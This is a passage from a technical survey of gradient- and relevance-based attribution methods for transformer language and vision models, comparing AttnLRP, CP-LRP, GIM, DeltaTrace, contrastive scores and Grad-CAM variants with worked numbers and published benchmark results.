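This rule doesn't conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. The softmax produces equal weights even when every attention score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. They assign that part to a bias term. In the two-position head, the value at position 1 and its attention weight each receive 0.375. The softmax rule reduces the attention weight's share to 1.10 × (0.375 − 0.75 × 0.375) ≈ 0.10, which the query and key split equally. The relevance scores then sum to about 0.48, and the remaining 0.27 of the output goes to the bias term.

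Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation at the softmax, which could assign relevance to an attention score of zero. The next step back then divided by that zero, or by the tiny ε that stands in for it. Achtibat and colleagues tried two such versions on a question about Mount Everest, using the language model Llama 2-7b. The relevance values reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, and the heat maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

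*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's softmax rule is exactly gradient × input. One can therefore run the whole method as gradient × input with three changes:

- At each product, divide the gradient by the number of factors.
- At each normalisation, hold the divisor constant.
- At each activation function g, replace the derivative with g(z)/z, so that the whole score passes through.

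It also follows that AttnLRP does nothing about attention self-repair or saturation, since the softmax keeps its ordinary gradient.

Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as an attention or normalisation layer, so each new type of module needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines the rules for elementary tensor operations, such as multiplication. LRP then works without further changes on any architecture whose operations all have rules.

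### Positional LRP

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs separate information about position. Some models add a position vector, either learned or computed from sines and cosines, to each token's embedding. Many current models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position.

AttnLRP and its predecessors assign no separate relevance to this information, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out. Their extension of AttnLRP treats each input as a pair made of a token and its position. If the model adds a position vector P to an embedding E, each entry of P receives its proportional share of the relevance of the sum z:

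R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(z)

With E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 8, the embedding receives 6 and the position 2. For rotary encoding, the position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This happens separately in each layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its position in all the layers. Because this sum leaves out negative relevance, the final scores need not add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

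Bakish and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2-7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, by restoring words in order of their scores. The area under the curve was 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for the position scores alone. On Llama 3-8B without fine-tuning, the area rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

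Position evidently provides useful information, but the gains are small and may not all come from the position rules. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that keeps each layer's positive relevance separate, the film-review result fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

### GIM: a flatter softmax

Edin and colleagues also hold the normalisation divisor constant and halve the gradient at products. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), adds a change to the softmax to counter self-repair. In the backward pass only, it recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature T:

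aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(sₘ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the weights more equal. Edin and colleagues use T = 2, which turns weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] into about [0.45, 0.45, 0.09]. In the earlier example with those weights, redundancy made the first score's gradient about 25 times smaller. With T = 2, redundancy makes it only about 6 times smaller, because the third position, which holds a different value, has more weight.

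The flattening should also help when a head is saturated. If the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, the factor aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) in the softmax derivative is about 0.02. Setting T = 2 raises it to about 0.11.

Edin and colleagues arrived at this change by trying out techniques and keeping those that best matched the effect of ablating several attention scores together; no derivation leads to it. On Llama-3.2 1B, the adjusted gradient matched the joint effect of ablating the two largest scores more closely than the ordinary gradient did. GIM scores a token by multiplying the adjusted gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and a baseline, the embedding of a whitespace token.

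The table shows how each method treats each operation.

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Positional LRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | Nothing passes | Ordinary gradient × input | As AttnLRP | Gradient at temperature 2 |
| Attention weight × value | All to the value | Half to each | As AttnLRP | Half to each |
| Query × key | Nothing arrives | Half to each | As AttnLRP, then on to position | Half to each |
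| Gated feed-forward product | Ordinary gradient, so double counting | Half to each | As AttnLRP | Half to each |
| Normalisation | Constant divisor | Constant divisor | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Whole score passes | Whole score passes | Ordinary gradient |
| Position encoding | No separate score | No separate score | Own score | No separate score |

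### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some language models contain a further product. Mixtral 8x7B replaces each feed-forward layer with eight parallel ones, called experts. At every position, a small linear map called the router gives each expert a score. The model runs only the two experts with the highest scores, turns their scores into gate weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted outputs:

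y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

The choice of experts contributes nothing to the gradient. A tiny change in x normally leaves the same two experts selected, so the derivative of the choice is zero. At a tie, the output jumps and has no derivative. Only the gate weights of the chosen experts, g₁ and g₂, vary smoothly.

Suppose the two experts' outputs would add 5 and 1 to the target at full weight, and the gate weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The layer then contributes 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4. AttnLRP splits each term equally between the expert and its gate weight, so the experts receive 1.5 and 0.2 and their gate weights receive the same amounts. The gate weights' relevance then passes back through the softmax to the router and the input. The result can reflect which words made the model weight the first expert more heavily than the second, but not which words made the router choose these two experts over the other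 six. Removing a word may also bring in a different expert, in which case a deletion test would measure a change that no gradient could have predicted.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on Mixtral with SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers annotators had marked in the text. For questions that the model answered correctly, the highest-scored token lay inside the marked answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP, 50% with CP-LRP and 56% with plain gradient × input. On Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model without experts, AttnLRP reached 94% and CP-LRP 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Mixtral to the additional softmaxes and products in its expert layers.

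This test measures agreement with the annotators more than faithfulness. It assumes that the model relied only on the marked words, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they compared all the positively scored tokens with the marked answer, the overlap was 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, and 0.72 for AttnLRP.

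The deletion tests on Llama 2-7b are better evidence of faithfulness. AttnLRP had the best scores in 2024, with 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia articles, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. AtMan has to run the model once for every token, while AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass.

### GIM against AttnLRP

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using six datasets that covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They defined comprehensiveness as the average fall in the output, as a share of the original output, as they removed tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scored. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, so lower is better.

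AttnLRP had no implementation for the two Gemma models. Averaging the published scores over the other five models and all six datasets gives:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM did better than AttnLRP on comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and worse in 9, with 4 ties. On sufficiency, GIM did better in 21 and worse in 5, again with 4 ties. Both methods do much better than the ordinary gradient, and the difference between them is small.

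Integrated gradients performed inconsistently across models. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, its comprehensiveness was close to zero for five of the six datasets. On Gemma-2 2B, its comprehensiveness equalled or beat GIM's for four datasets, but GIM had better sufficiency for all six.

Edin and colleagues also removed each of GIM's three changes in turn, using five models, including Gemma-2 2B. The averages over the six datasets were:

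| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature change is the new part of GIM, but it matters least. Without it, GIM differs from AttnLRP only in how it treats activation functions and in its baseline, so the two methods' similar scores are not surprising.

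Qwen-2.5 3B is an exception. On that model, removing the temperature change worsened average sufficiency from 0.40 to 0.53, more than removing the constant divisor did. Removing the constant divisor also improved comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.77. The best combination of changes therefore depends partly on the model.

Halving probably matters so much because double counting builds up with depth. If each of ten successive layers multiplies two quantities that both depend on the layer's input, the summed score doubles ten times, to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the output. An ordinary normalisation layer interrupts this growth because the scores before it sum to almost zero. Holding the divisor constant removes this interruption, so halving is needed too. Edin and colleagues found that the two changes together help considerably more than either does alone.

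### The bracketing of a product

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object that equal splitting can give different explanations for the same function. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the program first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, the rule works backwards as follows:

In (2 × 3) × 4, the bracket and x₃ = 4 each receive 12. The bracket's 12 splits equally between 2 and 3, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12.

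For 2 × (3 × 4), splitting the output of 24 equally gives 12 to x₁ = 2 and 12 to the bracket. Splitting the bracket's 12 equally gives 6 each to 3 and 4, so the final scores are 12, 6 and 6.

Conservation holds in both cases, and the function, its output and its gradients are the same, but the most important input changes from x₃ to x₁. This violates implementation invariance, the principle from Sundararajan and colleagues that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases. Leave-one-out gives each input 24, because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero.

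To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small attention model without a softmax that classified handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the model can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same result with the same learned weights. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients agreed perfectly. Integrated gradients was still inaccurate, as its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. The corresponding correlation for AttnLRP was close to zero in both versions.

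In a standard attention layer, the softmax comes between the two products, so they can't be regrouped in this way. Regrouping is possible in some mixture-of-experts layers. In Mixtral, for example, the gate weight multiplies an expert's output, which comes from a product of two linear maps, one of them passed through an activation function. If the code applies the gate weight last, AttnLRP gives it half the relevance and each of the other two factors a quarter. If the code applies the gate weight to one of those factors first, the gate weight receives a quarter. The model's output is the same in both cases, so rewriting the code could change the explanation without changing what the model computes.

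### Leave-one-out or deletion?

You and colleagues also disagree with Achtibat and colleagues about whether sending relevance through the softmax helps. You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time, measured the change in the predicted class's logit, and calculated how closely each method's scores correlated with these changes. They also ran deletion tests, which they scored, as Achtibat and colleagues did, by the gap between the two orders of removal.

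| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on single sentences, but the two agreed with it about equally well on whole reviews. You and colleagues write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in deletion tests, but in their results it did so only on SST, and by a small margin. On IMDB, CP-LRP was ahead.

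They then switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in only some layers of BERT. The correlation with leave-one-out improved most when these were the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that the rule's linear approximation is at fault. If the attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the gradient shows little difference between tokens, even though removing one of them could have a large effect.

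The two tests measure different things. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone is enough for a positive classification. A method that matches leave-one-out must score both words near zero. A deletion test keeps removing words until both are gone, so it favours a method that ranks both at the top. The correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, while a deletion test depends only on their order.

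Leave-one-out did poorly in the deletion test on whole reviews, with a gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. Long reviews probably contain many words that can substitute for one another, so agreement with leave-one-out is a doubtful measure of what the model relied on.

Queries and keys can still be important despite CP-LRP's good results on BERT. Consider the prompt "Alice's cat is black. Bob's cat is white. The colour of Bob's cat is". A head at the last position might attend to "white" because its query contains information about Bob. CP-LRP would credit "white", whose content the head copied, but it would give "Bob" no credit for directing the head there. "Bob" could still receive credit through other routes, such as the residual stream. Changing the last "Bob" to "Alice" should change the answer to "black", so an explanation that misses the role of "Bob" omits part of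 how the model found the answer.

The available experiments do not show how much this omission harms attributions in current language models. The experiments by You and colleagues covered only BERT and small networks without a softmax. AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues' method, on Llama 2 and Mixtral, but both models also have gated feed-forward layers, for which CP-LRP has no rule of its own. Some of AttnLRP's advantage may therefore come from those layers rather than from its treatment of queries and keys. A fairer test would add the halving rule for gated layers to CP-LRP and compare the two methods again.

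## How are gradients turned into scores for words and generated text?

Because tokens are discrete, attribution methods differentiate with respect to their embeddings. The gradient for each token has as many entries as its embedding, often thousands. Researchers must reduce these entries to one score per word. For generated text, they must also choose which of the model's many outputs to explain.

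### One score per token

Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the target with respect to it. The two common reductions are the dot product and the norm:

g · e = Σₖ gₖeₖ

‖g‖ = √(Σₖ gₖ²)

The dot product is gradient × input, summed over the entries. With g = (3, −3) and e = (1, 1), the dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, while the norm is √18 ≈ 4.2. A heat map based on the dot product would leave the word blank, and one based on the norm might show it as the most important word in the sentence.

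The dot product estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and here the effects of the two entries cancel. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the norm gives the largest effect that a small step of fixed length could have in any direction. In the example, the step with the largest effect raises the first entry and lowers the second. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the output. The most effective direction also may not lead towards another word's embedding.

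A variant of the dot product compares the word with a specific substitute. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates the effect of swapping a token for a meaningless one, with embedding e₀, as g · (e − e₀). If e₀ = (0, 1), the score is 3. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every token, whereas swapping N tokens one at a time takes N forward passes. The estimate assumes a constant slope from e to e₀, so saturation can make it badly wrong.

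Neither the norm nor gradient × input is consistently better in deletion tests. Liu and colleagues used both to rank tokens in six language models with one to four billion parameters, on two tasks. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. Each method did better in six of the twelve combinations of model and task.

In translation experiments, Nourbakhsh and colleagues always got better results from the norm than from averaging the entries. But they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which puts a word with a strongly negative average at the bottom of the scale even if it matters a lot.

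### A baseline for text

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline embedding e′ for each token. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the token's score is g · (e − e′). With g and e as before, the baseline (0, 0) gives a score of 0, (0, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0) gives −3. The baseline can therefore determine whether a word appears to support or oppose the output.

Besides the all-zero vector, a common baseline is the padding token, which fills short texts up to a standard length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that models do not train the padding embedding, so it could lie close to a meaningful word. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which BERT and similar models learn to treat as a missing word, but GPT-2 and many other text generators have no mask token. The average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary can be computed for any model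 and favours no particular word, but it does not represent a word, and the model never received it as an input in training.

### Paths between words

Most points on the straight path from a word to its baseline match no real word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue that gradients at these points are unreliable because the model was trained only on the embeddings of real words. Their method bends the path so that it passes close to real words.

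At each step, the method picks an "anchor" word from the current word's nearest neighbours. Every entry of the next point must lie between the current word's entry and the baseline's, so the method keeps the anchor's entries that do. It replaces each of the others with a value 1/m of the way from the current word's entry to the baseline's, where m is the number of steps. Suppose the word is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (3, 5) and m = 10. The 3 stays, but the 5 is outside the range 0 to 2, so it becomes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The next point is (3, 1.8), and the search continues from the anchor.

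Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three models of the BERT family and three sets of film reviews, with the padding token as the baseline. For DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on the SST-2 reviews, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.31. By their count, the method beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. But the correlation between closeness to real words and their main deletion score averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

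Enguehard points to another weakness of the path. Integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so halfway along, the model receives a whole sentence of half-words, which may have a different meaning or none. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps all the others unchanged. Enguehard tested the methods on the same models and datasets with both baselines. Averaging the published comprehensiveness scores over the nine combinations gives:

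| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (uses no baseline) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The discretized method beat ordinary integrated gradients in all nine combinations with the padding baseline but lost in all nine with the mask baseline. Changing the baseline therefore helped much more than bending the path, which casts doubt on the idea that the lack of real words along the path was the main problem. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) nevertheless propose another curved path in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and report that it beats existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering.

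A simpler explanation for the sequential method's good results is that, apart from numerical error, it ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does. By completeness, the scores for a word's entries add up to the change in the output when that word alone is masked, which is its leave-one-out score. Enguehard divides all the word scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. Leave-one-out needs only one extra forward pass per word instead of dozens of gradient computations. The results are therefore better evidence for masking words one at a time than for any particular path.

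Like leave-one-out, the sequential method also overlooks the importance of words that can stand in for one another. For a text of N words, it takes N times as long as integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain 2,000 long reviews with BERT.

### A contrast between two tokens

A sentiment classifier chooses between two classes, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show how this complicates attribution with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying"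 or "walking".

They therefore explain the difference between the outputs for two tokens, the one the model predicted and an alternative, which they call the foil:

f = z(target) − z(foil)

The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Contrastive gradient × input is therefore just one token's scores minus the other's. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the subtraction works:

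| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" − "crying" | "barking" − "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"From" has the highest score for "barking" alone, but it supports all three verbs about equally, so contrasting them almost removes its score. "Dog" explains why the model prefers "barking" to "crying", and "stop" explains why it prefers "barking" to "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same two words with GPT-2.

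When the score is a norm, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but the difference between the gradients is (3, −3), whose norm is about 4.2.

A contrast also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability is

∂ log p(target) = ∂z(target) − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ

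The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits in the vocabulary, so it already compares the token with the average token. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels these averages and leaves only the difference between the two logits. Attribution based on a single logit can credit an input word that raises every logit by the same amount, even though such a word changes no probability.

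Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had considered more likely. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement from the contrast is statistically significant but small. GPT-2's prediction was wrong in half of the examples, and there even the contrastive explanations raised accuracy only to 52.3%, barely above chance. Contrastive scores also matched the grammatical evidence in test sentences better than the ordinary scores did.

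### The whole distribution

Someone has to choose the two tokens to contrast. In translation, many next words may be acceptable, so choosing any one of them to explain would be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues instead look for the input tokens that would most change the model's entire distribution over next tokens.

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its gradient is useless here. At the actual input nothing has changed yet, so the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero for every token. The curvature is not zero, and at the model's last layer there is an exact formula for it:

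F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Fisher Scope scores tokens by their effect on the final vector y, from which the model computes its logits. It first finds u₁, the direction in which a small change in y alters the token probabilities most. This is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix F. The method then treats u₁ as a constant and scores each token by the norm of the gradient of u₁ · y, which needs only one backward pass.

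Fisher Scope is closely related to contrastive attribution. If only two tokens have nonzero probability, F reduces to p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ, where w₁ and w₂ are the two tokens' rows of W. The direction u₁ is then parallel to w₁ − w₂, so the scores equal the norm of the contrastive gradient up to a common factor. With more tokens, u₁ is a contrast between groups of tokens that the method finds automatically.

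A second method, Temperature Scope, uses the length of y as its target. For a fixed direction, a longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so Liu and colleagues interpret the scores as explaining the model's confidence. This interpretation is incomplete. Because y is the direct output of the final layer normalisation, its length varies only through that step's learned factors. Changes in the direction of y can also affect confidence, and the scores don't measure that effect.

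Across six models and two tasks, the better of these two methods significantly outperformed both integrated gradients and gradient × input in ten of the twelve combinations. Of the other two, integrated gradients did better in one, German–English translation with Gemma-3 4B, and the other was inconclusive. The margins were often small. On Llama-3.2 1B, deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the log-probability of a passage's last word by an average of 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with gradient × input and 0.26 with a random ranking.

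It is still surprising that the two methods won, since the test measured the probability of one particular token and neither method used the identity of that token. The comparison did not include AttnLRP, GIM or other methods that modify the backward pass. The two winning methods also use norms, so their scores have no sign.

### Attribution maps as a guide for a student model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attribution maps for whole translations by giving them to a student, a small translation model trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. They computed the maps on an existing translation model and used them to adjust the attention scores in the student's encoder. A map that captures how the source and the translation depend on each other should help the student translate.

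The measure was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Without a map, the student scored 25.8 for German to English. Multiplying its attention scores by the map gave these gains:

| Source of the map | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | +20.0 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | +11.8 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 |
| Gradient norm | +8.0 |
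| Gradient × input | +7.9 |
| GradientShap (random baselines and path points) | +3.3 |

These gains overstate how well the maps explain the original model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the human reference translation and gave them to the student during testing as well, so a map could help by leaking information about the answer. Attention weights are also already in a form that the student's attention can use. The best gradient method took its scores from the last encoder layer, while the others took theirs from the first, so its lead may come from the layer rather than the formula. Most of the maps made the translations worse when the researchers put them into the decoder's attention to the source sentence.

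### Long answers

To get one score per prompt word for a whole answer y₁, …, y_L, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Computing the gradient of this sum takes a single backward pass, but the sum can hide opposing effects. For example, a prompt word that raises the log-probability of one answer token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 gets a total of 0. Scoring each answer token separately would show both effects, but it requires one backward pass per token.

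Methods that use second derivatives need more computing resources. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its requirements grow roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens. The full method needed 47 GB of memory for 1,024-token inputs to a 14-billion-parameter model, and an approximate version needed 39 GB.

*GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two whole answers by applying integrated gradients to the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one. It sums the entries of each token's attribution, keeping their signs, and uses only 5 to 20 points on the path. In a check on two models with seven to eight billion parameters, removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores weakened it. This suggests that the signs were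 informative, at least for the tokens with the largest scores in either direction.

Some training methods instead treat the answer as the input and a verdict on it as the target. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a judge model assesses a long answer. The method uses gradient × embedding to score how much each token contributed to the judge's decision, converts the scores into shares with a softmax, and divides the reward among the tokens according to those shares. Because the shares are always positive, even a token that counted against the decision receives part of a positive reward.

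### Chains of reasoning

Attribution is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the prompt gives a departure time of 14:20 and a journey of 95 minutes. The model writes "14:20 plus 95 minutes is 15:55" and then answers "15:55". If the target is the answer alone, most of the credit may go to the "15:55" in the reasoning, which the model only had to copy, and little to the two numbers in the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this pattern in models that reason about images, where words in the reasoning get strong scores but the parts of the image they came from get weak ones.

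FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, passes the credit assigned to reasoning tokens back to earlier tokens in a few repeated steps. *Tracing the Evidence* argues that evidence can travel through more steps than this, and instead adds up the contributions over all direct and indirect paths.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the reasoning and the answer together as the target, so a prompt word also gets credit for the reasoning it made more likely. It runs the model twice on the same written response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. A single backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. At each operation, this pass uses the actual changes between the two runs instead of derivatives.

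Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 in the replacement run and 0.8 in the original, while the value it multiplies is 1 and 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor:

weight: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

value: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

The shares add up to exactly 2.2. Derivatives taken at the original input would give 0.6 × 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, which is too much. Since the shares add up to the total at every operation, the token scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability. But, as with AttnLRP, the shares can depend on how the code groups a product of three or more factors.

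Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on the language model Qwen3-8B, using 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In deletion tests, DeltaTrace had the best average on ten tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, its area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.35 for FlashTrace and 0.37 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace did best on the three tasks in which the model had to find several hidden items at once. With eight items, AttnLRP also did better than DeltaTrace.

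The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because both replace tokens with the end-of-sequence token and score the same fixed response. A separate test checked whether the top-ranked sentences included all the facts that annotators had marked as necessary for a question. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of the 48 questions (87.5%) and DeltaTrace on 41 (85.4%).

DeltaTrace needs modest time and memory for such a long target. Explaining 16 examples took about 11.4 seconds in total and at most 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for the one-step version of FlashTrace. DeltaTrace computes attention in small blocks and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them, so its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. The arithmetic in attention still grows with the square of the length.

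These scores leave out part of the prompt's influence because the response stays fixed. If the departure time changed to 14:30, the model would probably write 16:05 and answer accordingly. DeltaTrace replaces prompt tokens and measures only how much less likely the old response becomes. Finding out what the model would write instead requires changing the prompt and generating a new response.

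## How are heat maps made for vision transformers, and how far do they agree with the model?

The tokens of a vision transformer are patches of the image. The standard model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned linear map turns them into an embedding. The model adds a position vector to each embedding and puts an extra token, the class token, in front of the sequence. This token begins as a learned vector with no information about the image and collects it from the patches through attention. After the last of 12 blocks (each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer), the classifier computes its logits from the class token alone.

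Heat maps for vision transformers come in two resolutions. A backward pass to the pixels scores each pixel separately, but the result is often noisy. A method that stops at the tokens gives only 196 scores, which software then stretches over the image.

### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM was built for convolutional feature maps, and a transformer has none. At any point in ViT-B/16 there are instead 197 vectors with 768 entries each. The usual adaptation goes as follows:

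1. Choose a block and a point inside it, and record the 197 vectors there.
2. Drop the class token, which has no place in the image.
3. Lay out the other 196 vectors as a 14 × 14 grid, in the original order of the patches. Each of the 768 entries now forms a grid that stands in for a feature map.
4. Weight each grid by its average gradient and combine the grids, as in a convolutional network.
5. Enlarge the result 16 times to cover the image.

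The counterpart of the last convolutional layer is the output of the last block, but using it gives a blank map. The last attention layer is the final point at which information from the patches can reach the class token. After it, the feed-forward layer and the final normalisation process each position separately, and the classifier uses only the class token's vector. Changing a patch's final vector therefore cannot change the logit, so the gradients in step 4 are all zero, and so are the weights.

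The vectors that enter the last attention layer affect the class token through their keys and values, so the popular library pytorch-grad-cam takes its vectors from the normalisation just before that layer. Other implementations keep the final output but take the weights from the class token's gradient, which is not zero. The map is then not blank, but it colours patches whose final vectors have no effect on the logit. It shows only how far each vector points in a direction that would raise the logit if the class token moved that way.

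In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in each block where a map could be taken: the two normalisations, the attention weights, the outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward output and the output of the whole block. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, and there are two ways of weighting, so Grad-CAM has well over 100 versions for the same image and class. The researchers computed them for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one, but a plausible map may not be faithful to the model.

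They then examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and recorded what each paper offered in support of its method:

| Support for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or explicit use of earlier work on transformers | 26 |
| Earlier work on transformers, without saying whether they used its method | 18 |
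| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| No source at all | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 specified their own method and 13 adopted one of those methods. For most of the others, readers cannot tell which of the many possible maps was printed, and the authors were free to pick the most convincing one. The maps were only illustrations in 135 of the 175 papers, but in the other 40 they were part of a method or used as a measurement, so a different version could have changed the results. The sample comes from one search of three publishers' open collections, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

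The same ambiguity affects comparisons between methods. In Achtibat and colleagues' deletion test on ViT-B/16, "Grad-CAM" scored only 0.27, compared with 0.80 for gradient × input. Their version multiplies the last attention map by its gradient and has no channel weights, so the result is weak evidence about the procedure above.

Models that combine images and text restrict the choice further. Many have attention layers that take their queries from text tokens and their keys and values from image patches. Such a layer outputs one vector per word, so its output can't be laid out as an image. Only the image vectors that go in and the attention weights still have an entry for every patch. The weights give a separate map for each word, and in an example from Wall and colleagues, the map changed considerably with the choice of word and layer.

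### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention

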